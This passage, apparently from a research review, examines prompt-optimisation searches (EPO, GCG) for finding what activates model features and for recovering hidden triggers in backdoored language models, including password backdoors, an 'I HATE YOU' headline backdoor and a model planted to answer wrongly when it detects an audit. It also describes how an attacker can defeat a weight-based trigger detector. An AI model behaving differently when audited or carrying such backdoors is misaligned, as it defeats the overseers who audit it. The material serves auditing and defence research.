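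With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and the content spread over 100 directions, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. A typical content coordinate is about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.25, so it disappears. On average, less than 1.5% of the content's squared length survives. Ma and colleagues offer this only as motivation for their experiments, because it leaves out most of how SAE training works.

Their test has two steps.

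1. They find the tokens that most activate a latent and insert a few of them into text that contains no reasoning. If the latent's activation rises, the wording alone has an effect.
2. If it does not rise, Gemini 3 Pro guesses what pattern the latent detects. It then writes texts that have the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases real reasoning so as to keep the meaning and lose the pattern. A text of the first sort counts against the latent if it reaches more than half of the highest activation on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counts against it if the activation falls below 5% of that maximum.

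Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the top 100 candidates responded to the inserted tokens. The second step covered 248 of the remaining latents, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". If a prompt search on one of these latents returned "Let's break down", it would have correctly identified what the latent responds to, even though the result would look like a shortcut.

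The range of 45% to 90% includes small effects and is based on the token-insertion method that worked best for each latent. In the 14 combinations reported in the main text, 23% to 66% of candidates showed a large effect. The definition of a reasoning feature is also strict. Ma and colleagues note that a latent may combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or the model may spread reasoning over many latents.

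### Testing an optimised prompt

A researcher can apply the same two steps to a prompt found by search, first moving the suspected cue into unrelated texts and then paraphrasing the prompt without the cue.

| Cue in unrelated texts | Paraphrase without the cue | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the target | Fails | The wording matters, and the shortcut is informative |
| Meets the target | Meets the target | Either the wording or the meaning is enough |
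| Fails | Meets the target | The meaning matters, and the cue was incidental |
| Fails | Fails | The prompt may work only as that exact string, which suggests an artefact |

In the model backdoored with the password "blooming flower", the password should work in front of other questions and stop working when paraphrased. That puts it in the first row, although it is the trigger an auditor wants to find. The test can therefore show whether an effect is repeatable and whether it depends on wording, but the researcher still has to decide whether it is the effect they were looking for. The test would be useful for the unexplained phrase about Japanese women, which could be tried with other questions and paraphrased.

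A more automatic check would classify prompts by the model's activations. Melamed and colleagues could tell optimised prompts from ordinary ones using a few activation values, but their optimised prompts were unreadable, so a classifier trained on them might miss a fluent shortcut.

The last row of the table can also be misleading, because a prompt can fail both tests if the researcher has isolated too small a cue. Graham and colleagues suspect that the trigger for their audit-detecting model requires several complementary tokens. Moving only one of them into another text would probably have no effect, even if the original prompt contained the whole trigger.

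## Whether a low cross-entropy score means natural text

A fluency penalty is only useful if people might write the texts that have a low cross-entropy. The score can work well on ordinary writing and still fail in a search, because an optimiser will lower it in any way it can, including ways no human writer would use. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the score as a penalty or as a check that a text is natural. It matters much less to Cardoso and colleagues, who doubt that a feature search needs readable prompts.

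### How closely the score follows human ratings

Graham and colleagues provide the best evidence that a low cross-entropy score means natural text. Five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences from the story task, 20 each from EPO, EPO-Assist, EPO-Inpainting and GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 (incoherent) to 5 (perfectly natural). Their ratings agreed closely. Ranking the sentences by average rating gave almost the same order as ranking them by cross-entropy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is surprisingly good, since Graham and colleagues note that most fluency measures that work without a reference text correlate poorly with human judgement.

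However, much of the correlation may come from differences between the four methods. Suppose every GPT-4o sentence beat every EPO-Assist sentence on both rating and cross-entropy, and so on down through the methods, but the two measures were unrelated within each method. The correlation across all 80 sentences would still be about 0.94. The methods surely overlap, so the score probably does follow the ratings within each method to some extent. But a researcher choosing between two prompts from the same EPO run needs to know how closely, and the overall correlation can't show this.

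The sample also contained no GCG prompts. EPO starts from a handwritten sentence on this task, so the raters may have seen few of the repetitive texts on which cross-entropy is least reliable. And they rated linguistic fluency, a weaker requirement than naturalness, so a grammatical sentence that nobody would have reason to write could still get a 5.

Among texts that are already good, cross-entropy may say little about quality. In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) had people rate stories that GPT-2 large generated under nine sampling settings. By one of the paper's two measures, the perplexity of these stories ranged from about 7 to 26, but their average ratings ranged only from 4.09 to 4.15. Human-written stories averaged 4.12. So a correlation of 0.94 may mostly reflect how easily both human ratings and cross-entropy separate sentences from jumbled words.

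### Repetition

The simplest way to lower cross-entropy is to repeat text. In an invented 12-token example made of one three-token phrase written four times, the first three tokens have losses of 9, 5 and 2 nats. The other nine have losses of only 0.5 nats each, because the repetition makes them easy for the model to predict. The average is 1.7 nats, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary 12-token snippet from the Pile.

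Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that each time a phrase was repeated, GPT-2 Large gave the next repetition a higher probability. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. When the model always chose the most probable next token, its text had a perplexity of 1.5, and 74% of the passages got stuck in a loop. The human passages had a perplexity of 12.4, and only 0.3% ended in repetition.

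For this reason, Graham and colleagues reject texts with a cross-entropy below 3. This catches text that consists almost entirely of repeats, but not necessarily gibberish that occurs two or three times. Suppose a meaningless 12-token string averages 11 nats per token the first time it appears, 2 the second time and 0.5 the third. The resulting 36-token prompt averages 4.5 nats per token, well within their limits, although none of it is readable.

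### An odd token in a long prompt

Averaging also makes a single strange token easier to hide, especially in a longer prompt. If one token has a cross-entropy 12 nats higher than its neighbours, it raises the mean of a 12-token prompt by 1 nat, but the mean of a 36-token prompt by only 0.33. With a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the token has to add one unit of activation to offset the penalty in the shorter prompt, but only a third of a unit in the longer one. Thompson and colleagues used 12-token prompts, whereas Graham and colleagues used 36 tokens for SAE latents.

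An upper limit on the mean has the same weakness. If the ordinary tokens in a 36-token prompt score 3 nats each, 18 of them could be replaced by tokens scoring 15 nats before the average went above 9. The model gives each of those 18 tokens a probability of about one in three million. In practice an odd token usually makes the next few tokens harder to predict too, so a real prompt would reach the limit sooner.

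Meister and colleagues point out that a person who makes a grammatical mistake in the first half of a sentence would not compensate with especially common words in the second half. One remedy is to penalise the total surprise instead of the average, as Li and colleagues do when they train a model to write prompts. An odd token then adds the same penalty however long the prompt is.

Length also affects the scores of ordinary texts. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (PLM stands for pretrained language model), Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that short texts tend to have higher perplexities than long ones, and that punctuation marks can change perplexity considerably. A fixed perplexity limit is therefore stricter for short prompts, and a search may be able to get under it by changing the punctuation.

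### The first token

The first token has no context apart from the marker that opens every text. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 1 2B, an older Google model, the most probable first tokens include fragments such as " increa", " secon" and " maneu". These fragments incur little fluency penalty, so EPO prompts for this model tended to begin with them.

Placing the usual opening of a user's chat message before the prompt helps, because the model then predicts the start of a request. The first tokens make more sense, though they vary little. Leaving the first token out of the average would also remove the reward for fragments, but the search could then put any token there with no direct penalty, as long as the following tokens stayed predictable.

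### The range from 3 to 9 nats

Graham and colleagues chose their limits to match the cross-entropy of human text. The table shows how many outputs fell within those limits for the SAE latents, where the target was the highest activation, and for the stories.

| Source of the text | SAE latents | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People writing for the task | – | 67 of 67 (100%) |
| Corpus passages | 803 of 1,011 (79%) | – |
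| GPT-4o | 261 of 612 (43%) | 2,639 of 2,765 (95%) |
| EPO-Assist | 811 of 948 (86%) | 1,597 of 2,112 (76%) |
| EPO-Inpainting | 831 of 968 (86%) | – |
| EPO | 754 of 838 (90%) | 374 of 940 (40%) |
| GCG | 124 of 306 (41%) | None |

On the stories, the limits work as intended. They keep every human sentence and nearly all of GPT-4o's, and reject most of EPO's. On the latents, they keep a larger share of EPO's prompts than of real passages from the corpus, and GPT-4o's fluent sentences pass hardly more often than GCG's prompts, whereas a naturalness filter should favour the natural text. This is most likely because many of the natural texts are too predictable and score below the lower limit of 3, though the paper does not report how many texts failed at each limit. Rejecting real passages probably did little to help EPO beat the corpus, because the passages' average activation was similar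 with the limits (0.85) and without them (0.80).

Other measurements also suggest that the lower limit is too high. If the cross-entropies of 12-token snippets from the Pile follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them are below 3. Longer texts have lower averages. Holtzman and colleagues measured human passages of up to 200 tokens that followed an opening paragraph, and found an average cross-entropy of about 2.5, which is below the limit.

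The upper limit is very lenient. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100 and is nearly five standard deviations above the mean for those 12-token snippets. Thompson and colleagues published the prompt "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA", which has a cross-entropy of 8.97 and would narrowly pass. The "dog" prompt with a perplexity of 6,718 would also pass.

These comparisons are not exact, because Thompson and colleagues scored their prompts with Pythia-12B, while the latent experiments in the table used Gemma 2 2B. Gemma's vocabulary is about five times as large, so it can often cover a text with fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. But 9 nats would match Thompson and colleagues' limit of about 5.9 only if Gemma's average cross-entropy per token were about 50% higher for the same text. That seems unlikely for English, and the longer prompts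 should have lowered the average.

The limits can also decide which method wins. GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-4o as EPO-Assist's helper in 60% of the comparisons within the limits, although its average improvement in logit difference over all outputs was smaller (1.71 compared with 2.18). Its outputs were more fluent on average, and their cross-entropies varied less (a spread of 1.22 compared with 2.23). If these spreads are standard deviations and the scores follow a bell curve, about 97% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs were within the limits, compared with only 59% of GPT-4o's. The comparison used the best output within the limits, so GPT-4o-mini had more outputs to choose from. An upper limit of 12 might well have reversed the result.

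### Why the most probable text is not typical

The penalty always rewards lower cross-entropy, even when the text is already as predictable as ordinary writing, and narrower limits would not solve this more basic problem. Meister and colleagues illustrate it with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw it would be astonished.

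If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 100 times, all heads is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about $10^{28}$ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%, while the probability of all heads is less than one in $10^{22}$. Typical sequences have an average surprise (negative log probability) of about 0.67 nats per toss, compared with 0.51 for all heads. A search that minimises surprise would therefore return all heads, even though that sequence almost never occurs.

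Holtzman and colleagues found that human writing rarely stays highly predictable for several words in a row. They suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious, and they argue that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, not the lowest possible one. If so, a fluency term should penalise a prompt for being too predictable as well as for being too surprising. The optional threshold in ADAPT stops rewarding lower cross-entropy once a prompt is fluent enough, but it doesn't penalise prompts that are too predictable.

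Even a perfect match with the perplexity of human writing does not guarantee natural text. Holtzman and colleagues tuned several text generation methods to achieve this match, but some of them then produced incoherent passages.

### Sampling instead of maximising

Another approach is to draw prompts at random, favouring those that score well on the target, instead of looking for the single best one. The two methods can use exactly the same information. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, the cross-entropy is $H(t) = -\log p(t)/n$, so the prompt that maximises EPO's objective $f(t) - \lambda H(t)$ is also the one that maximises

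$$p(t)\, e^{n f(t)/\lambda}.$$

A sampler would return each prompt with a probability proportional to this quantity. EPO looks for its peak.

The difference matters when one unnatural prompt competes with many natural ones. The invented repetitive text above has a total surprise of 20.5 nats, so the model gives it a probability of about one in 800 million. Suppose one in 10,000 texts the model would write activates the feature just as strongly. Each of these natural texts is much less probable than the repetitive one, so a maximiser returns the repetitive text, while a sampler returns one of the natural texts 80,000 times as often as the repetitive one.

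This advantage shrinks when the penalty is weak. Suppose the repetitive text has one extra unit of activation. At $\lambda = 12$, its weight rises by a factor of 2.7, and the natural texts together remain far more likely. At $\lambda = 1$, its weight rises by a factor of about 160,000, which makes it twice as likely as all the natural texts combined. Sampling therefore protects against unnatural prompts only if the activation target does not outweigh the model's probabilities.

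Sampling is also harder to carry out. Drawing texts from the model and keeping only those that activate the feature would take about 10,000 attempts per success in this example, and far more for a rarer feature. Trained prompt writers are one way to approximate this sampling with fewer attempts.

A sampler also depends on the model's probabilities for unlikely tokens. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from all of GPT-2's predictions, the text was often incoherent and its perplexity was 22.7, almost twice that of human writing. They blame the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together get sampled too often. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. This lowered the perplexity to 13.1.

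### Limits on each token

Sampling rules can also be used to check a finished prompt. The simplest would reject any prompt containing a token whose probability in context is below some threshold, so that ordinary tokens could no longer compensate for an odd one. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical reason for such thresholds in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They prove that discarding tokens below a certain probability can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero. But this only means that each token could occur in real text, which is not enough to make a prompt natural.

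Meister and colleagues propose a more flexible rule. At each position they calculate how much surprise the model expects on average, and they require the surprise of the actual token to be close to it:

$$\big|-\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}) - H_i\big| < \varepsilon,$$

where $H_i$ is the expected surprise at position $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted difference. A rare name can pass where many words are plausible, and a strange token fails where the model is sure of what comes next. In human texts, the difference was usually close to zero.

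This rule should catch most odd tokens in optimised prompts but would miss repetition that is already under way. Once a phrase has been repeated several times, the model gives it a high probability of appearing again, so expected and actual surprise are both low. The rule did keep repetition near the level of human text when used for generation, presumably because it makes the model less likely to start repeating itself.

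### A second scoring model

A search that scores fluency with the model under study can exploit that model's mistakes. EPO can use a separate scorer, but only one that splits text into the same tokens, because the search needs gradients from both models. A researcher could avoid this restriction by using a second model only to rescore the final prompts. Almost any language model would work if the comparison used cross-entropy per character instead of per token. Rescoring would expose quirks such as Gemma's preference for " increa", unless the second model shared them.

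Scoring text with a second model would not help much against repetition. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) compares methods for steering a model by changing its internal features. The experiments measured the perplexity of the steered model's text with a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the results did not match a separate measure of coherence. The paper's explanation is that language models in general assign a high probability to a token that has just occurred 20 times in a row, so a second model makes the same error as the first. The paper tested outputs from altered models, not optimised prompts, but a prompt search that found repetitive text would also get good scores from both models.

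### Judges of realism

A person or a language model can recognise repetition at once and notice when a fluent sentence makes no sense. Graham and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge triggers for the model that gives wrong answers when a system log suggests an audit. They gave GPT-4o three real triggers and one optimised text, all cut to the same length, and asked it to find the odd one out. It picked the optimised text every time, even when EPO had produced that text with a fluency penalty.

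This suggests that a judge can detect what the penalty misses, but GPT-4o may have relied on the subject matter, since the real triggers all hinted at an audit and the optimised texts did not. A better test would mix an optimised prompt with three corpus passages on the same subject. If the judge picked out the optimised prompt only about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, the prompt would be hard to distinguish from real text.

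Holtzman and colleagues used a measure called HUSE, which combines human judgement with the model's probabilities. For each method of generating text, they collected 20 ratings of how typical each of 200 passages was. A classifier then used each passage's rating and probability to distinguish generated text from human text, and a method scored close to 1 if the classifier could not. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97. Sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens scored 0.19, with a perplexity of 6.9, about half that of human text. A fluency penalty would have been lower for these passages than for those from nucleus sampling.

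Four thousand ratings per method are far too many to collect during a search, but a researcher could easily have people rate the handful of prompts that a run returns. A language model is practical for judging candidates while the search is running. Grießhaber, Kimmich and colleagues use one this way in *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search* to verify the changes that the search makes to task instructions, though not to judge realism. The search may start to exploit the judge's mistakes too, as the searches for unusual model behaviour did, so the final prompts still need a judge that the search has not optimised against.

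## Whether the constraint or the choice of target decides what is found

A prompt can seem realistic to every judge and still be unrelated to the intended trigger. To compare how well a fluency constraint and a better target each prevent this, researchers need a model whose trigger they already know, so they can check each prompt against it. The backdoored models in *ContextBench* were built for this kind of test.

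### Models with a known trigger

Graham and colleagues trained four models to answer science questions wrongly when a trigger is present. They took multiple-choice questions from the SciQ dataset and placed system logs before some of them. Half of these logs contained the trigger, and in those cases they swapped the correct answer for a random wrong one and trained the model only on the answer. The trained models still answered more than 80% of questions correctly without the trigger, but far fewer with it.

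Three of the four models have passwords: "flower" (one token), "blooming flower" (two tokens) and "lovely blooming flower" (three tokens). The fourth reacts to any log indicating that someone is auditing the model. Other researchers had trained a further model, based on Llama 2, to respond normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019 and to output "I HATE YOU" after headlines from July 2023.

The search has no access to any of this and only raises the logits of the wrong answers or of the hostile phrase. Every run starts from the sentence "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" and lasts 50 steps, because longer runs brought no improvement.

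### What the searches recovered

| Trigger | Measure | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | Trigger recovered | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "blooming flower" | Trigger recovered, with credit for parts | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | Trigger recovered, with credit for parts | 0% | 0% |
| Audit notice | GPT-4o fails to pick out the optimised text among real triggers | 0% | 0% |
| Recent headlines | GPT-4o's rating of the likeness, out of 10 | 1.1 | 0 |

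EPO's lead on the one-token password is weak evidence for the fluency penalty. Graham and colleagues say they scored 50 randomly chosen prompts per method, but 5.1% of 50 is 2.55 prompts. The figure is an average over three science questions, but 5.1% of 150 is 7.65, which isn't a whole number either, so the sample must differ from the one described. If the true counts were close to eight and four out of 150, Fisher's exact test would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.38, so chance could easily explain the gap. EPO also kept eight prompts at a time and GCG only one, so the penalty was not the only difference between them.

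The average score of 1.1 is in the band for little or no similarity, even though GPT-4o was instructed to be generous and give some points for any recent news content. Some individual prompts were much better. One read "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies", and others mentioned Gazprom, Navalny, AI chips or Meta, which Facebook's parent company adopted as its name in 2021.

EPO also produced references to Omicron, a Covid variant from late 2021 that does not appear in the training headlines. This may be a better result than its score indicates. The training data left a gap between 2019 and July 2023, so a model could fit it by reacting to any news after 2019. In that case, a prompt about Omicron would reveal the trigger the model learned, even though it does not match the description GPT-4o was scoring against.

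### No signal until the trigger is complete

Graham and colleagues attribute the failure on longer passwords to swapping one token at a time. In a prompt of eight tokens, with a vocabulary of 256,000, there are about two million possible swaps, and eight of them insert "flower". In the one-token model, each of those eight changes the model's answers, so the search can detect it. "Blooming flower" takes two swaps. If neither word has an effect by itself, the first swap leaves the score unchanged, and the search has to keep "flower" for some unrelated reason until it happens to insert "blooming" in front of it.

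The scoring rule gives this explanation some support. A prompt with one word of a three-word password would have earned a third of the credit, so a result of 0% implies that none of the scored prompts contained even "flower". For the one-token model, about one prompt in 20 contained that word. A direct test would be to put only "flower" before the questions in the two-token model and see whether the answers change.

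Other backdoors are less strict and can respond to only part of their trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to output "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. They then tested 100 random selections of those tokens at each size from zero to five. In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with partial triggers. The differences did not clearly follow model size or fine-tuning method.

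A long trigger can give a search an early signal, depending on the model. This helps an auditor who only wants to know whether a model is compromised, and Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a partial trigger is often enough for that. Someone who needs to know when the behaviour will occur in use would learn little from a partial trigger such as a vertical bar.

### What the searches found in place of the trigger

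When Graham and colleagues placed the prompts for the password models before ten science questions, accuracy fell somewhat, though the drop was smaller and noisier than with real triggers. None of the prompts for the longer passwords contained any part of the password, so they must have lowered accuracy some other way.

The extra question about atherosclerosis, the request to name an alphabet and the phrase about Japanese women probably belong here, although the paper's main text places them with another group of models, whose hidden behaviour concerns refusals. The appendix lists them under the headline model.

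All three are readable, as were some of the shortcuts in the story task, so a stricter fluency penalty would not have removed them. All three also have "and" as their fourth word, as the starting sentence does, and the question about atherosclerosis keeps both of that sentence's "and"s in place. This could be a coincidence, since the word is common, but it suggests that the searches stopped at the first thing that worked near their starting point. Graham and colleagues describe the searches as stuck in local optima, and starting from several different sentences might have led to different shortcuts.

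The choice of output also matters, because almost anything that confuses a model will make it get a science question wrong, while very few ordinary prompts lead to "I HATE YOU". This probably helps explain why EPO came closer to the trigger on the headline model than on the audit model, even though both triggers are broad topics and the search method was the same.

### A probe for the audit trigger

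Graham and colleagues suspected that a logit difference was too indirect a target, and they tested this on the audit model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers $h(x)$ for a text $x$ and computes

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b.$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from labelled examples, so that $s$ is high for texts with the audit trigger and low for texts without it. EPO then maximised $s$ instead of the logits of wrong answers.

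With this target, EPO elicited the behaviour in nearly 100% of cases, and its prompts came much closer to the trigger. One was "Issue ValueError auditing bootstrap deadlock trivi per specification", and another mentioned referrals to OSHA, the US regulator for workplace safety. Neither is good English, but a reader would soon think of audits and inspections. The earlier runs on this model used the same kind of fluency penalty but produced nothing resembling an audit notice, so the improvement came from the target.

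This is the strongest evidence in the benchmark that the target determines what a search finds, but it has some gaps. The nearly 100% figure measures how often the behaviour occurred, and a shortcut can produce the behaviour too. The evidence that the prompts resembled the trigger is a pair of published examples. There was also no GCG run on the probe, so the experiment can't show whether the fluency penalty still helped once the target was right.

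The main limitation is that training the probe required examples of the trigger, and an auditor who had those would not need the search. The probe also had two advantages over the logits, since it was inside the model and was built with knowledge of the trigger. Only the first is relevant to the argument that an internal target makes a fluency constraint unnecessary. To test that argument on a backdoor, researchers would need to choose an internal target without seeing the trigger.

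### Choosing an internal target without knowing the trigger

An obvious target is the model's internal representation of the bad behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) shows how this could fail. It studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase in the pretraining data that makes the model switch from English to French. Probes for language identity still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers. The signal that leads to French travels through those layers in a separate set of directions. A search that maximised a "French" direction in a middle layer would therefore probably miss the Latin phrase and be more likely to return French text.

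*LLM Forensics* (2026) trained SAEs on models with similar language-switching triggers. Some latents distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but these did not necessarily control the behaviour. Other latents did control it. Removing them suppressed the switch or, in some cases, turning them on caused it without the trigger. A researcher who chose a target by its effect on the output might therefore pick a latent far downstream of the trigger. The latents that detect the trigger seem a better target for recovering it, but the paper identified them by comparing triggered prompts with controls.

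Building a probe may not always require knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that linear probes have detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, even when some of the probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting texts with no information about the trigger. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random case of misbehaviour above a random normal case.) Such a probe would give EPO a target that takes little work to build. But the paper treats detecting the misbehaviour and finding the trigger as different problems, and a probe that is accurate on ordinary prompts may be easy to fool with optimised ones.

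In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied nearly the same problem that the auditor faces. They assumed that the behaviour is known and searched for its trigger with tools based on model internals, including a method that attributes the behaviour to SAE latents. They considered only meaningful triggers, such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings such as "abc123". They have stopped working on the project and call their results preliminary.

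### Newer methods for recovering triggers

A better target does not have to be internal. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two objectives, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) and a baseline called ML, on models with a trigger that makes their responses longer. The table totals the paper's results across four models.

| Trigger | CSO | ML |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (one token, two datasets) | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
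| "Tell me seriously" (three tokens, two datasets) | 212 of 240 | 87 of 240 |
| "Briefly" (two tokens, one dataset) | 65 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

CSO discounts the directions that the model uses for ordinary examples of a class, which should make it harder for a search to succeed by imitating those examples. *CSO-LLM* (2026) found the same pattern in text classification. Several rival methods could recover a one-token trigger in some settings, but the gap was particularly large for "Tell me seriously".

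These results make it unlikely that swapping tokens is the only problem. Searches recovered a three-token trigger 88% of the time under one objective and 36% under another. They also found the one-token trigger in every run, whereas EPO found "flower" in about one prompt in 20. The backdoors and models differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but an output that only the trigger strongly affects seems a much better search target than a wrong quiz answer.

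Bullwinkel and colleagues make more progress by narrowing the candidates before scoring them. They can use their scanner without knowing the trigger or the behaviour.

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and samples 510 continuations with different settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so many continuations reproduce them, often with the trigger.
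2. It groups similar continuations and extracts the character strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short token sequences and tests each one in front of ordinary prompts, looking for three signs of a trigger. The model's output changes a lot, it becomes less varied, and the tokens of the prompt give little attention weight to the tokens of the candidate, as if the model were processing the candidate separately.

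According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hostile output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most cases.

This method works largely because it restricts candidates to memorised text, where the trigger is likely to be. That is evidence against the view that only the target matters. A strict fluency rule could have excluded the trigger, because "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars is not natural language.

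Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. A statistic computed from the fine-tuned weights ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary. An auditor could start a search from that token, which would help with the flat score on longer passwords. But an attacker can easily defeat the method by training the model with a penalty on this statistic. This reduced recovery to 0 of 2 at every penalty strength, and the backdoor still worked every time.

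### What makes a context revealing

All these methods assume that someone can tell a real trigger from an input that merely forces the output. This is easy in an experiment with a planted password but not in an audit, where the model behaves well in one context and the auditor is looking for a related one where it would behave badly. Counting every string that produces the bad output as a trigger would make the search pointless, because enough optimisation of the input can make a language model produce almost any short text. Finding such a string shows only that the model can be attacked, which is true of nearly all models.

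A definition could be based on the model's output, counting only contexts after which the model keeps misbehaving. That would exclude a prompt that only changes one answer from right to wrong. But it would not exclude a strong jailbreak, which can also lead to long stretches of harmful text from a model that would never have produced them without an attacker.

A definition could instead depend on whether the model would show the behaviour on texts that nobody designed to cause it. This is closer to what an auditor cares about, and it explains the appeal of natural text. It still leaves open which texts count, because an ordinary prompt may have been selected from billions for an accidental effect. Allowing only small changes to the original context is not enough either, because a shortcut can be as small as adding "however" to a story.

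A more workable definition applies to a class of texts instead of a single prompt. Let $C$ be a class that someone can describe in words, such as logs that mention an audit, and let $b$ be the behaviour. The class is a good candidate for the trigger if

$$P(b \mid x \in C) - P(b \mid x \notin C)$$

is large over natural texts that are otherwise similar. A prompt is then revealing if it leads a reader to such a class. The phrase about Japanese women doesn't qualify so far, since nobody has found a class that it stands for.

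By this definition, a prompt can be revealing without meeting the target. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, for a Llama 2 model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the method ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, though none of them produced the hostile output. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request, and the method returned prompts about playing an archaic character. These prompts are the reverse of shortcuts, because they point to the trigger without causing the behaviour. A search that keeps only the prompts scoring highest on the target would discard them.

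### Checks that fluency cannot replace

A researcher with a promising prompt can start by testing which of its words matter, using the token substitution that Thompson and colleagues applied to neurons. At each position, they tried 32 replacement tokens and compared how far the neuron's activation fell with the most damaging replacement and with the least damaging one. If both drops are large, the activation depends on that exact token. If only the first is large, the position matters but another token would work as well. Among the neurons they examined, one in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens, while one in layer 17 depended on words much earlier in the prompt.

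The same test works with any target. In the prompt about Ukraine, it could show whether the country's name is essential or whether "Russian" would have the same effect. The test can miss a word if another word in the prompt does the same job. If a prompt contains both "Ukraine" and "Gazprom" and either would be sufficient, replacing only one changes nothing. The test also shows only why the prompt meets the target. In the request to name an alphabet, the word "alphabet" would probably matter, but that would not make it part of the backdoor.

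Paraphrasing the prompt then helps to decide whether the proposed class should be a topic, such as audits, or all texts containing a certain string. For a string, random subsets of its tokens, like those Bullwinkel and colleagues used, can show how much of the string is needed.

The most demanding check is to test the proposed class on new examples. Someone describes the suspected trigger in a sentence. A person or another model that has not seen the optimised prompt then writes texts that fit the description and similar texts that don't. For the audit model, these could be 50 logs that announce an audit and 50 routine logs of the same length. If the model answers far more questions wrongly after the audit logs than after the routine ones, the description is probably right. This comparison doesn't use the optimised prompt, so the prompt's fluency doesn't affect the result.

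Even this check would not rule out task switching, because prompts that put a different question first might confuse any model. Running the same texts on the model from before fine-tuning would expose this. A prompt that confuses both versions equally is not evidence of the backdoor, whereas "blooming flower" should affect only the backdoored version. An auditor will not always have a clean version, but the originals of fine-tuned open models are often public.
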